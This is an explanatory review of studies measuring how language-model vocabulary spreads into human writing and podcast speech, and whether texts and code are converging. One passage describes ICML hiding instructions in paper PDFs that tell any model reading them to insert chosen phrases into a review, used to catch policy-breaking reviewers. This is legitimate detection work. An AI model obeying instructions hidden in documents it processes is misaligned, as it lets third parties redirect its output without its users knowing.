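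Changes in people's own writing could explain a larger share of the rise in common words than in rare ones. If authors had doubled their own use of "delves", that would explain only one twenty-seventh of its 28-fold rise in biomedical abstracts. Yakura and colleagues found far smaller rises in unscripted speech, where people can't paste model text. So most of the surge in the rarer marker words is probably model text. But "these" became only about 50% more common, and a modest change in people's habits could explain much of that increase. The newer and higher estimates of the model-written share rely on such common words.

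### Other reasons for a rise

A trend that began before 2022 can explain part of a rise. If "meticulous" had been gaining half a use per 100,000 words each year, it would have reached 12 after four years without any models, and the share in the example would be 17% instead of 20%. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) allowed for such trends in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, an earlier version of their study. They extended past rises but never falls, which keeps their estimates cautious. When they ran the same calculation for 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its expected frequency by more than one percentage point. Ordinary drift over two years therefore seems small, although the simulation with 2010 abstracts shows that it adds up as the baseline ages.

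A sudden change at the end of 2022 is good evidence against slow drift, but it can't separate text the models wrote from a change in people's own writing, because both would begin after ChatGPT's release. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026), which looks for breaks in scientific writing trends, also cautions that the release was not a randomised intervention and that timing alone does not establish a cause. It found changes well beyond research about language models, but they differed in strength and sometimes in direction between fields.

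The kinds of text being compared may also have changed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) covers 44 years of papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction. During that time the conference changed its submission format, page limits and types of paper, which can affect how often words appear. Bekkerman and colleagues found that the words that surged after 2022 are about twice as common in abstracts as in the body of a paper, and were before ChatGPT too. If a collection came to include shorter papers, in which the abstract takes up more of the text, these words would become more frequent even if nobody wrote differently.

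The choice of words is another source of error. Kobak and colleagues took their marker words from those whose use had risen unusually fast in 2024, and chose the ten common ones to make the combined gap as large as possible. Any list made this way will favour words that rose for several reasons, including uptake. The study left out words about particular subjects, which removes the effect of new research topics but not the effect of fashions in style. A safer method, which Juzek used for news, is to choose the words from model output without looking at how their use changed afterwards.

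Estimates that rely on *m* also have to be updated as models change. If newer models use "meticulous" only 35 times per 100,000 words, a count of 20 implies a share of 40%, twice the original estimate. The value of *m* also depends on what users ask for. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) told GPT-4o-mini to avoid "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" and "showcasing" when revising abstracts. It used these words less than it did without the instruction, but did not drop them entirely. Authors lower *m* further when they delete such words themselves because they recognize them as signs of AI.

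In most studies, researchers don't know who used a model. The University of Warwick describes an analysis of 4,820 student reports written over ten years. Their language became more formal, sophisticated and positive after 2022, but the analysis did not assess any individual student's use of AI. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025) reports longer essays and more marker words in an online course, also without confirmation of which students had used a model. Text pasted from a model, habits students formed in their own chats with one and phrases borrowed from classmates would all look the same in these data. Non-users may also be rare among students, since one survey cited by the university found that up to 88% used ChatGPT for assessments.

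### Writing that no model has touched

The obvious remedy is to measure *h* directly, in recent text that people are known to have written alone. That sample must contain almost no model text. Suppose people still use "meticulous" 10 times per 100,000 words and models use it 60 times, but 6% of the supposedly unaided text came from a model. The word will then appear 0.94 × 10 + 0.06 × 60 times per 100,000 words, or about 13. Contamination alone would therefore produce the same result as the uptake in the example.

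Handwritten exams would come closest to meeting this standard, and universities may still hold scripts from before 2022. No one seems to have compared the use of marker words in exams from before and after that date. Such a study would need similar questions and similar students in both periods, and would have to account for candidates who memorise phrases from model-written revision notes. Ren and colleagues know of no general way to get verified recent writing except paying people to produce it, and they warn that paid writing also differs from other writing.

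Keystroke logs are easier to collect. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) analysed 1,447 writing sessions, along with records of programming from before and after models became available. Help from a model showed up as bursts of text far above the writer's usual pace, and writers kept that text almost word for word. The analysis almost perfectly separated sessions in which people had handed over the whole task from authentic work, flagging fewer than 0.5% of authentic sessions. It could not separate ordinary collaboration with a model in this way. That is a serious limitation here, because a writer who takes a few suggestions from a chatbot may pick up the same words a study is counting.

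Where participants are recruited also matters. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave 250 people a survey about drones and recorded their typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs. They estimated that fewer than 10% of participants from Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants, used a model, compared with more than 80% of those from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They detected no use in the Prolific group they had asked not to use AI. However, they had no independent proof of who had used a model, and they would probably have missed anyone who read an answer on a phone and retyped it. Model use by somewhat fewer than 10% of participants could still be enough to produce a result that looks like the uptake in the example.

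A promise not to use a model is weaker evidence than a log. The stricter of ICML's two policies for its 2026 reviewers banned models. To check compliance, the organisers hid instructions in each paper's PDF telling any model that read it to include in the review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this check detected model use in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban.

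The trap catches only careless use, where a reviewer gives the PDF to a model and copies its answer, so the real number must be higher. In the separate survey of ICML reviewers, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted some use, though some of that use may not have affected the wording of a review. Reviewers under the ban had either chosen it or said they would accept either policy, so they were probably more willing than most to work without a model.

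ICML could still provide a useful comparison. Its *LLM Policy* states that the organisers used random assignment partly as an experiment on the two policies. Among reviewers who would accept either policy, those under the ban should have similar writing habits to those without it. Comparing reviews written under the ban with reviews from before ChatGPT could therefore estimate the change in *h*, if most of the reviewers obeyed the ban. No results on wording have appeared.

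A randomised experiment on essays has the same strength. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness. They barred 45 of them, chosen at random, from using a model, offered the other 55 a built-in chatbot, and recorded every exchange with it. Twelve of the 55 chose not to have the chatbot generate any of their essay. People who decline a model probably write differently from those who accept one, so the 45 are a better source of unaided writing than the 12. But the study has no essays on the same question from before ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the way these people write without a model has changed.

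Researchers could also run a detector over recent text and keep whatever it classifies as human, but this is the least reliable remedy. A detector may raise few false alarms simply because it misses a lot of model text. Park and colleagues found that a detector called Binoculars flagged almost none of the manuscripts from before ChatGPT, but Geng and Trotta found that its scores hardly changed when GPT-4o-mini revised an abstract. Detectors can also miss text from new models. When GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, Ren and colleagues had it write abstracts, and Pangram's detector recognised AI involvement in only 34% of them. Pangram reported 99.5% in its own test at the time, and its detector did much better on Ren and colleagues' abstracts after an update in May.

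Filtering also removes evidence of uptake, because people who have absorbed a lot of a model's style are the most likely to be flagged and dropped from the sample. The remaining sample may therefore underrepresent the people whose own writing has changed most, while still containing too much model-written text.

### Places and periods without access

If a government blocks a model, pasted text should disappear quickly, while any words that people have absorbed from the model should remain in their writing. Italy's government temporarily banned ChatGPT over data privacy on 31 March 2023, which was close to such a test. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared the work of Italian software developers with that of developers in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban.

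The study measured programming activity, not wording, and the ban would have been a poor test of uptake anyway. The ban came only four months after ChatGPT's release, and Italians must have written much of what they published during it before it began. Other tools also remained available. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on OpenAI's technology.

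Longer restrictions on access to the models give people more time to pick up the models' words second-hand, from what they read and from colleagues abroad. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) used six languages spoken mainly in countries without official access to ChatGPT as a comparison group. It notes that people there could still reach ChatGPT through a VPN (software that hides a user's location) or while travelling. Four of the countries gained official access in November 2023.

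People in countries without access to ChatGPT may commonly evade the restrictions. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) estimated ChatGPT use in 15,299 scientific preprints and found it 2.2 percentage points higher in countries without access than elsewhere, after allowing for field and date. In a subset of 2,220 preprints, estimated use was lower in countries without access, but the difference was not statistically significant.

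These estimates are based on the wording of the preprints, so they also can't distinguish text ChatGPT wrote from a change in scientists' own writing. A preprint by a scientist in a country without access might contain "delve" because she got around the block and used ChatGPT, or because she had read the word in dozens of recent papers by people who use ChatGPT. The method counts both as use of ChatGPT, although only the latter would be second-hand influence.

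## Have people taken up the models' words in unscripted speech?

Recordings of spontaneous speech come close to measuring how people use words unaided, the quantity *h*. This is hard to measure from written documents because they may contain text pasted from ChatGPT. Someone who says "meticulous" while answering an unexpected question is using their own vocabulary, wherever they first picked up the word.

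Much public speaking is prepared in advance. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the abstracts of machine-learning papers with recordings of more than 1,000 conference talks. Eight words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, including "significant" and "crucial", became more common in both after 2022, but the rise was smaller in the talks. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that speakers may have used a model to prepare their talks or slides. Reading a model's sentence off a slide is not very different from pasting it into a paper. Yakura and colleagues found a rise in "delve" in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, but those speakers may also have prepared with a model. Their main analysis used podcasts.

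### Finding conversations without a script

The July 2026 version of the study starts with about 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes published between January 2017 and April 2026. Software checked ten minutes from the middle of each episode and kept the episode only if at least two people spoke and exchanged turns at least four times.

This removes monologues, but two people can also read from a script. Three research assistants who did not know the purpose of the study listened to clips from 399 episodes and rated how spontaneous they sounded. They counted filler words, hesitations, repetitions and slips, and used five in 30 seconds as the dividing line between scripted and spontaneous speech. Yakura and colleagues trained a classifier on these ratings, and it was correct for about 90% of the episodes held out from training. Filtering with the classifier left 824,634 episodes,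 or 737,083 hours of audio.

They transcribed everything with the same software, because a change of software can look like a change in speech. In YouTube's own transcripts, for instance, "um" suddenly became more common around May 2020, probably because YouTube had switched to a program that writes it down. They also used a language model to check what the favoured words meant in context, so that mentions of Taylor Swift would not count as uses of "swift".

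The word counts could include enough scripted speech to affect the results substantially, because the classifier judged only the middle of each episode, while the counts cover all of it, including the introduction and any advertisements the host reads aloud. An episode counts as containing "delve" if anyone says it once, so a host who opens with "today we delve into", from notes drafted with ChatGPT, and then chats freely for an hour adds as much to the count as a guest who says the word in conversation. Several of the other words in the study, such as "innovative", "showcase" and "groundbreaking", are ones an advertisement might use. Repeating the counts on only the middle of each episode would show how much the introductions and advertisements affect the results.

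### Building a counterfactual for each word

The scores for how strongly ChatGPT favours each word rest on scientific abstracts that Yakura and colleagues had three versions of OpenAI's GPT model edit. If *p* is the share of abstracts that contain a word, the odds of finding it are *p* / (1 − *p*), and its score is

score = ln(odds after editing / odds before editing)

A word that appeared in 1 of every 1,000 original abstracts and 52 of every 1,000 edited ones would score about 4. "Delve" had the highest score, above 4. Because the score depends only on how models edit text, nobody could choose the words by looking at which ones had become more common on podcasts.

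Each word then needed its synthetic control, the weighted average of other words that stands in for a world without ChatGPT. For "delve", the procedure was as follows:

1. Remove the 20 words closest to "delve" in meaning. If people switched from "explore" to "delve", then "explore" would become rarer because of ChatGPT and would be a poor guide to a world without it.
2. Keep only words that the models neither favour nor avoid.
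3. From these, choose the 100 "donor" words whose frequency had followed the most similar path to that of "delve" over the six years before ChatGPT's release.
4. Find the weighted average of the donors that best matches "delve" over those six years. No weight can be negative, and the weights must add up to 1.
5. Carry the same weighted average forward past November 2022 and compare it with the actual frequency of "delve".

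If the weighted average implies that 25 of every 1,000 episodes in a month would contain "delve", and 36 do, the word appears in 44% more episodes than in the counterfactual.

In the control for "delve", 82% of the weight comes from an odd set of donors, "arc", "dose", "convey", "trauma" and "Mars", and "dose" alone makes up a fifth. Podcasters probably said "dose" unusually often during the COVID vaccination campaigns. If they said it less afterwards, the control would have fallen and made the rise in "delve" look too large. But this can't explain much of the result, because the unadjusted rate of "delve" per word spoken in science and technology podcasts rose to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rise also appeared with several other ways of choosing and weighting the donors.

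Yakura and colleagues used two kinds of placebo test to check whether their method finds effects where there are none. In the first, they replaced "delve" with each of the 100 donor words in turn and built a synthetic control for that word. ChatGPT should have had little effect on these words, so the gaps between them and their controls after November 2022 show how large a gap can arise by chance.

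The second test repeated the analysis of the most favoured words as if ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months, all early enough for the following 18 months to end before the real release. The average change in trend was close to zero for these false dates and clearly positive for the real one. The resulting *p*-value is 0.034, about the lowest that 28 comparisons allow. But the 18-month periods overlap heavily and together cover only about four years, so they amount to far fewer than 28 independent tests. The change was also largest when the assumed release date was September 2023, ten months after the real one. That would fit a gradual uptake, but it means the test doesn't single out November 2022.

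### The rise in podcast speech

The table shows how far use of "delve" was above or below its counterfactual, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The third column gives how many of the 100 placebo words did at least as well as "delve" in the first period.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Placebo words with as large a rise | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
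| Science and technology | +44% (+22% to +63%) | 0 | −15% (−35% to +8%) |
| Education | +32% (−5% to +75%) | 5 | −11% (−40% to +31%) |
| Business | +31% (0% to +67%) | 3 | −30% (−50% to +3%) |
| Sample not selected by topic | +9% (−15% to +32%) | 21 | −35% (−57% to −7%) |
| Sports | −7% (−40% to +41%) | 66 | −38% (−68% to +13%) |

The evidence for a rise is strong in science and technology, moderate in business and education, and absent elsewhere. One would expect this order if people who talk about technology for a living encountered ChatGPT's language first. However, the interval for sports is wide enough to include a rise of 41%.

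A single word could become more common for unrelated reasons, so the researchers also tested 3,535 words in the science and technology podcasts. Of the 36 with the highest scores (the top 1%), 28 became more common relative to their controls, 13 of them by more than chance would easily explain. The other eight became less common, two of them clearly. The effect was weaker among words with lower scores, and leaving out "delve" made little difference. On average, the frequency of the 36 words relative to their controls grew about 7% a year faster after the release than before, which adds up to about 11% over 18 months. When the researchers randomly shuffled the scores among the words, the same calculation rarely gave more than 3% a year.

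So the typical favoured word rose much less than "delve" did. Yakura and colleagues also report a median peak of about 50% above the control, but a word's peak is not a good guide to its usual level. "Meticulous", the planner's word, is among the words that rose and stayed up.

Comparing speech with writing helps to distinguish pasted model text from words people have taken up themselves. "Underscore" is one of the two model-favoured words that clearly became less common on podcasts. But *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* found that it became about ten times as common between 2022 and 2026 in papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Most of the increase in writing therefore probably comes from text the models wrote, although some authors may have taken up the word for formal writing only.

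Words that ChatGPT avoids show a similar contrast. Geng and Trotta found a continuing decline in "is" and "are", which ChatGPT tends to edit out, in abstracts on arXiv, a website for research papers. On podcasts, the words that ChatGPT avoids did not become less common. A model can remove words from a text, but people who read its output can only notice and copy the words that are there.

### The same podcasts, before and after

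Yakura and colleagues sampled different shows in different months, so part of the rise could have come from new podcasters who already talked that way. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, took equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022 from each of 17 popular science and technology podcasts. The sample contained 1,326 episodes and 22.1 million words. They looked for 34 words that earlier work had linked to models, and found 20 of them.

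Together, those 20 words became about 23% more common. A comparison group of 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "investigate" for "delve", rose by about 3%, which could easily be chance. Of the 20 words, 14 rose and 6 fell. Five of the rises were statistically significant ("surpass", "boast", "strategically", "align" and "significant"), and so were two of the falls ("crucial" and "realm"). The rise in "align" may just mean that podcasters were talking more about aligning AI with human values.

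"Delve" rose by 47%, almost the same as in the larger study, but the increase was not statistically significant because the sample was small. The word went from roughly 30 uses to 50. The two studies' results differ more for other words. "Crucial" rose in the science and technology podcasts that Yakura and colleagues analysed, but fell by a quarter in these 17.

With so few shows, one host's habits can greatly affect the results. Lex Fridman's interview podcast supplied about 21% of the words from before 2022 and 31% of the words from after 2022. Matching the number of episodes did not prevent this, because his episodes became longer. The periods also differ, since the later one here runs into 2025, when some of the best-known marker words were already in decline.

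Anderson and colleagues used only the synonyms as a counterfactual, and they leave the cause open. Many of the favoured words were becoming more common before ChatGPT, so models may only have sped up an existing trend. Because speech changed much less than scientific writing, the researchers attribute most of the change in writing to people using models as a tool.

### Picking up a word from a chatbot

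The podcast studies can't show how a word gets from a model into someone's speech. The picture-guessing game, which Yakura and colleagues ran in April 2026, tests one way this could happen. Over 12 rounds, each player worked out from the chatbot's answers which of six pictures it was looking at, then described that picture aloud. The synonyms included verbs, such as "repair" and "fix", and adjectives, such as "glossy" and "shiny". The researchers registered their plan before collecting the data.

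During the game, players used a word 61% of the time if the chatbot had used it and 17% of the time if the chatbot had used its synonym. In the later test without the chatbot, the figures were 58% and 23%, so most of the effect remained.

Players had to describe the new pictures for someone who would play the game later, so some may have kept the chatbot's words because those seemed to be the game's terms. This objection applies less to the final task, in which players saw a picture with two labels and chose the one they would prefer to use. They picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, when 50% would mean no effect.

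The experiment shows that a short chat with a chatbot can change which of two familiar words comes to mind first. It does not show that the change lasts beyond a few minutes, or that people learn unfamiliar words this way. Yakura and colleagues describe the effect as similar in size to the one that studies have found when people talk to each other, which makes it more plausible that the planner could pick up a word from her colleague.

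### Avoiding words that sound like AI

The rise of "delve" did not last. The gap between its actual and counterfactual use on podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024 and then closed, and by the winter of 2025–26 estimates of the gap were below zero in all five groups. In writing, the word rose much further and fell back just as fast. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* counted 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in the human-computer interaction papers in 2022, 0.64 in 2024 and 0.06 in 2026.

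One of the two main explanations is that people began to avoid the word. Geng and Trotta found that "delve", "intricate" and similar words started to fall in arXiv abstracts in April 2024, just after two widely cited papers had named such words as signs of ChatGPT. GPT-4o came too late to have started this decline, since OpenAI released it in May and a change of model would have taken time to show up in published abstracts. "Significant" kept rising. A less widely cited paper had named it, and it is a common word that arouses little suspicion.

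The other explanation is that the models changed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* argues for this because only some of the words that researchers had identified as signs of AI use became less common. Use of "delve", "realm" and "showcase" fell, while use of "underscore", "nuance" and "enhance" stayed high. Authors trying to hide their use of AI would presumably have cut those too.

Measurements by Yakura and colleagues suggest that both explanations are partly right. When GPT-3.5 edited arXiv abstracts, it raised the odds that an abstract would contain "delve" about 380-fold. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo raised them about 100-fold, and GPT-4o about 40-fold. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, the odds were slightly lower than for human authors. The switch to newer models could therefore have removed most of the extra uses in 2024 even if no author had noticed the word. But GPT-4o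 still overused it, so a complete return to the 2022 level probably also required some authors to avoid or remove the word, unless they had moved to other models that didn't overuse it.

If models stop producing "delve", people stop picking it up from them, and its use in speech should drift back to where it would have been without the models, with little reason to fall further. In the podcast sample not selected by topic, its use was 35% below that level, which suggests that people were deliberately avoiding it. The evidence for this is thin, because only that sample shows a fall that chance does not easily explain, and only just. The estimate of how often people would have said "delve" without the models is also less reliable because it extends more than three years past the period that the researchers fitted it to.

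People seem to avoid mainly a few notorious words, not every word that models overuse. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) suggests that authors keep "underscore" because it sounds right in a scientific paper, but replace "delve" and "showcase" because they sound less academic. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited a model's drafts to match their own style. They removed every "dive" and "endeavor", which were rare to begin with, but seldom removed AI-associated words overall. Some of these words, such as "exploring" and "guiding", appeared roughly 20 to 50 times in the model's text and at most once in the comparison texts.

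The words that people most like to track, such as "delve", are also known as signs of AI, so some speakers may avoid them. Suppose 100 podcasters each say "delve" once a month. After ChatGPT's release, 30 of them start saying it twice a month, while another 30 read that it is a sign of AI and stop saying it. The monthly total is still 100, although models have changed how 60 of the podcasters speak. The flat result for sports podcasts could reflect a similar mixture or no influence at all.

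People can also avoid the models' words without any contact with a model. A person who has never used ChatGPT can stop saying "delve" after reading a newspaper article about the word, which would be a reaction to the models' reputation.

In the large podcast study, the rise in 28 of 36 favoured words is better evidence than the rise in "delve" alone, because few listeners would recognise "boast" or "surpass" as a sign of AI.

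### Whose speech changed?

The podcast studies count words in episodes but don't record which speakers used ChatGPT or what they had read. Suppose half the speakers on science and technology podcasts were users. "Delve" would rise 44% if users said it 88% more often and non-users didn't change, or if both groups said it 44% more often. The podcast data fit both cases, though the first would involve no second-hand influence on non-users and the second would involve a great deal.

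The pattern across topics doesn't show whether speakers picked up the words by using chatbots or through other people's use of them. People who host science and technology podcasts are probably more likely than most to use chatbots, but also to read text written with one and to have colleagues who use one. The experiment can't separate the two explanations either, because 96% of its players had already used a chatbot before the game.

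Some linguists expect that non-users are affected too. Fortune (2025) reports that Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of AI, thinks people who don't use the technology can pick up its phrases because so much online text and email now comes from it. This is reasonable, and the network simulation by Yakura and colleagues shows how such a spread could work, but neither is a measurement of non-users. Anderson and colleagues think firmer evidence would be extremely difficult to get. Researchers would have to follow the same speakers for a long time and record how much model-written language they encounter, how they use AI themselves, and how their word choice changes.

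## Is writing becoming more alike?

A word can become more common without making people's writing more alike. If half of all planners start writing "meticulous" and the other half never do, the word has spread, but planners' reports differ more than before. Homogenization means that texts by different authors differ less, so a study of it has to compare texts with one another.

Texts can become alike in their words, sentence structure, points or conclusions, and any of these can happen without the others. Suppose the transport planner and a planner in another city each write a report on widening a road. Both could fill their reports with words like "meticulous" and "underscore" and still make opposite recommendations.

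| What becomes alike | Usual measure | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Lexical diversity scores, or the overlap between the words of two texts | A diversity score describes one text, not the difference between two |
| Syntax and phrasing | Share of word sequences that occur in more than one text | Standard legal text, and changes in the number or length of the texts |
| Meaning | Average similarity between text embeddings | Text length and shared topics |
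| Viewpoint | Share of texts that take each position | Mistakes in classifying the positions |

### Counting words and phrases

The simplest lexical diversity score is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The road and the bridge" has four different words out of five, which gives 0.8. The score falls as a text gets longer, because words such as "the" repeat. A score called MTLD largely avoids this problem by measuring the average number of words before a text's vocabulary becomes repetitive.

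By this measure, vocabulary at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction has become more varied. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* compared the first 1,500 words of papers from 2021–2023 with those of papers from 2024–2026 and found that the typical MTLD score rose from 91 to 109, the largest three-year change in the conference's 44 years. In language technology, by contrast, Miletić and Falk had a model improve 3,000 passages written by people and found that the improved passages were less lexically diverse than the originals.

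Neither result establishes whether texts are becoming more alike. If a model adds "nuanced", "underscore" and "intricate" to every paper, each paper's vocabulary grows, but the papers also become more similar to one another.

Counting shared phrases is a more direct test. For each year, the CHI study drew 25 papers at random, kept the first 2,000 words of each, and calculated the share of distinct four-word sequences that appeared in at least two papers. It repeated the draw 60 times and averaged the results. The number and length of the papers were fixed because more papers, or longer ones, will share more phrases by chance.

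The share averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020 and never went above 0.41%. It was between 0.42% and 0.45% every year from 2021 to 2025, then returned to 0.39% in 2026. Papers therefore shared slightly more phrasing for a few years, but the timing doesn't fit ChatGPT. The rise began in 2021, three years before the first CHI papers that could have been written with ChatGPT, and disappeared in 2026, when use of models was probably at its highest. In an early version of the analysis, many of the most widely shared phrases in the 2020 papers came from the publisher's copyright notice, which the software had mistaken for the authors' prose.

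The papers did change a great deal in other respects. Given one paper published before 2024 and one published later, a classifier using only grammatical words such as "of" and "across" could tell which was later about 86% of the time. But this shows only that the papers moved in a common direction, which can happen without their becoming more alike.

### Measuring meaning

To compare meanings on a large scale, researchers use embeddings. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow in a space with several hundred dimensions. The usual measure of similarity between two texts *x* and *y* is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

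similarity = (*x* · *y*) / (|*x*| × |*y*|)

The cosine similarity of two texts is 1 when the arrows representing them point the same way and 0 when the arrows are at right angles. The average over all pairs of texts in a group measures how alike the texts are. Researchers often interpret a rise in this average as people coming to say the same things.

In August 2026, a study reported that conservatives on Reddit had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release, while progressives had not. It covered 6.06 million comments from two political forums, and the result held up under several statistical methods. Its author withdrew it in November. Liu (2026), in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*, explains that the similarity score had mostly measured comment length.

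The original study computed an embedding for each comment by averaging the numbers that a network called DeBERTa produced for each word. Averages vary less when they include more items. The average of 150 dice rolls is nearly always close to 3.5, while the average of ten is often well above or below it. Similarly, the embeddings of long comments all lie close to a common centre, and therefore to each other, whatever the comments are about.

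In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths and found that the longer versions scored as more similar to one another. The average similarity was 0.904 when the comments were cut to their first 10 words and 0.968 at 150 words. That difference of 0.064 is eight times the effect that the August study attributed to the period after ChatGPT's release, although the writers and topics were the same at both lengths.

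On the forum, the average conservative comment shrank from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. As comments got shorter, the score fell, which looked like growing variety. The statistical model projected that the score would keep falling. When it didn't, the gap between the forecast and the actual score looked like homogenization that had started with ChatGPT.

Liu and Shu also ran a placebo test, in which they replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length from anywhere in the data. This preserved only the comment lengths. The difference between conservatives and progressives was still 81% as large.

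To correct the problem, Liu switched to a network trained to recognise similar meanings, compared comments only within five length bands, and averaged the results. The jump in similarity among conservatives then shrank from 0.96 standard deviations to 0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.21 to 0.48). The interval excludes an effect of the original size but not a smaller one. The result also depends on the baseline years. With a baseline starting in 2021 instead of 2019, similarity rose after the release among both conservatives and progressives in the conservative forum, but among neither group in the progressive forum. Something may have changed in the conservative forum, but it was not specific to conservatives.

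Longer texts can lead to the same mistake. On Super User, a question-and-answer site about computers, similarity rose by 1.62 standard deviations after ChatGPT's release, which could easily be mistaken for homogenization by AI. But the average answer had also grown from 103 to 109 words, and similarity in the placebo data rose even more, by 1.90 standard deviations. Researchers also can't assume that longer texts always score higher, because the effect differs between networks. The length of Reddit comments barely affected the scores from one network that Liu and Shu tested.

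Shared topics also raise the similarity score. The Reddit comments became more similar in the weeks of major political events, when commenters were discussing the same news, and the effect was gone by the sixth week.

Liu and Shu examined 31 studies of homogenization and found that the length problem is mainly a risk for those that use unsuitable networks or compare different periods, since the length of texts tends to drift over time. Randomized experiments are much safer. In a well-known experiment by Doshi and Hauser, people wrote short stories with or without an idea from a model, and the stories written with an idea were more alike. Liu and Shu re-analysed 293 of the stories with three networks and found the same effect with each. However, a common correction, which subtracts the average embedding and rescales what is left, reversed the effect, so correcting the scores can also lead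 to wrong conclusions.

### New websites

The broadest study of homogenization, *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), ran Pangram's detector on monthly samples of English-language websites that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. By May 2025, the detector classed about 35% of these new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

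The average similarity between the embeddings of AI sites was 0.0701, 33% higher than the 0.0526 for other sites. Months with more AI text also had higher similarity overall (a correlation of 0.47). AI sites had an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for other sites, and the web as a whole became more positive as the share of AI sites grew.

Dolezal and colleagues found no significant loss of stylistic diversity. The correlation between AI text and similarity of style was 0.24, but with only 33 monthly samples, it had to exceed about 0.34 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It is also unclear what the test measured, because the results section describes a comparison of style embeddings, while the methods section describes counting the three-character sequences that two texts share, which is a crude guide to style. However, 83%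 of the US adults surveyed agreed that individual writing styles are disappearing into a uniform voice.

The finding on meaning has weaknesses too. The researchers did not adjust similarity for length, and any other steady change in the web over those three years would also correlate with the growing share of AI text. Even if the finding is right, it may not be evidence of how people write.

### How a pool can converge when people do not

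Take a collection in which a fraction *a* of the texts come from a model and the rest from people. If you pick two texts at random, both come from the model with probability *a*², both come from people with probability (1 − *a*)², and otherwise there is one of each. The average similarity of the whole collection is therefore

*S* = *a*² × *S*(model, model) + (1 − *a*)² × *S*(human, human) + 2*a*(1 − *a*) × *S*(model, human)

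Suppose human texts have an average similarity of 0.30 to each other, model texts 0.50 to each other, and a model text and a human text 0.35. Before models arrive, the average for the collection is 0.30. Once models write 35% of it, the sum looks like this:

| Pair | Share of all pairs | Average similarity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from a model | 12.25% | 0.50 | 0.061 |
| Both from people | 42.25% | 0.30 | 0.127 |
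| One of each | 45.5% | 0.35 | 0.159 |
| All pairs | 100% | | 0.347 |

The average has risen from 0.30 to about 0.35, although the human texts are exactly as varied as they were before.

The collection can also seem to become more varied for the same reason. If model texts were so unlike human ones that the mixed pairs scored only 0.20, the overall average would fall to about 0.28, even though the model texts were very similar to each other.

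The Internet Archive result could arise even if people's writing is not converging. If AI sites resemble human sites exactly as much as human sites resemble each other, raising the AI share from zero to 35% would lift the overall average similarity from 0.0526 to about 0.0547, and similarity would rise with the share of AI text. Testing whether people are converging would require tracking the average among human-written sites alone, and a detector can only identify those sites approximately.

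Convergence of the pool still matters, because non-users who read the web read from the whole pool, and a narrower one gives them less variety to learn from. But this is a change in what they read, and their own writing may not have changed.

### Same wording, different approach

Wording is hard to separate from meaning in prose, because a different point usually needs different words. It is easier in computer code, where two programs can do the same thing with different names for everything. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) analysed 61,565 programs submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem, so a change of topic is less likely to be mistaken for a change in how people write.

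The choice of random seed in code has become much more uniform. A seed is a starting number that makes a program's random results repeatable, and almost any number will do. Many programmers choose 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT came out, about 42% of the submissions that set a seed used 42. The earlier trend would have raised this share to about 55% by May 2026, but it reached 91.9%.

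For whole programs, Burtch used one measure based on the literal text and another based on embeddings designed to capture what code is meant to do. He tested both on artificial programs that combined five methods with five naming styles. As intended, the text measure grouped the programs by naming style and the embeddings grouped them by method.

After ChatGPT's release, the text of submissions to the same contest became steadily more alike. The average distance between them had been about 0.78 and began to fall by 0.0017 a month relative to the earlier trend. Distance measured with embeddings fell less, by 0.0007 a month, and that fall was not statistically significant. Variable names and the code for loading and plotting data converged most, while the choice of machine-learning algorithm did not. Burtch suggests that programmers tell an AI assistant which method they want and leave the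 rest to it, so the parts they delegate come out the same.

The evidence that wording converged is stronger than the evidence that approach did not. The confidence interval for approach runs from a fall of 0.0021 a month to a rise of 0.0006, so it includes a fall as fast as the one in wording. Contests with more signs of AI use also had somewhat more similar approaches. A separate measure counts the independent directions in which a contest's submissions vary. It fell for wording and, if anything, rose slightly for approach, which supports Burtch's reading more clearly.

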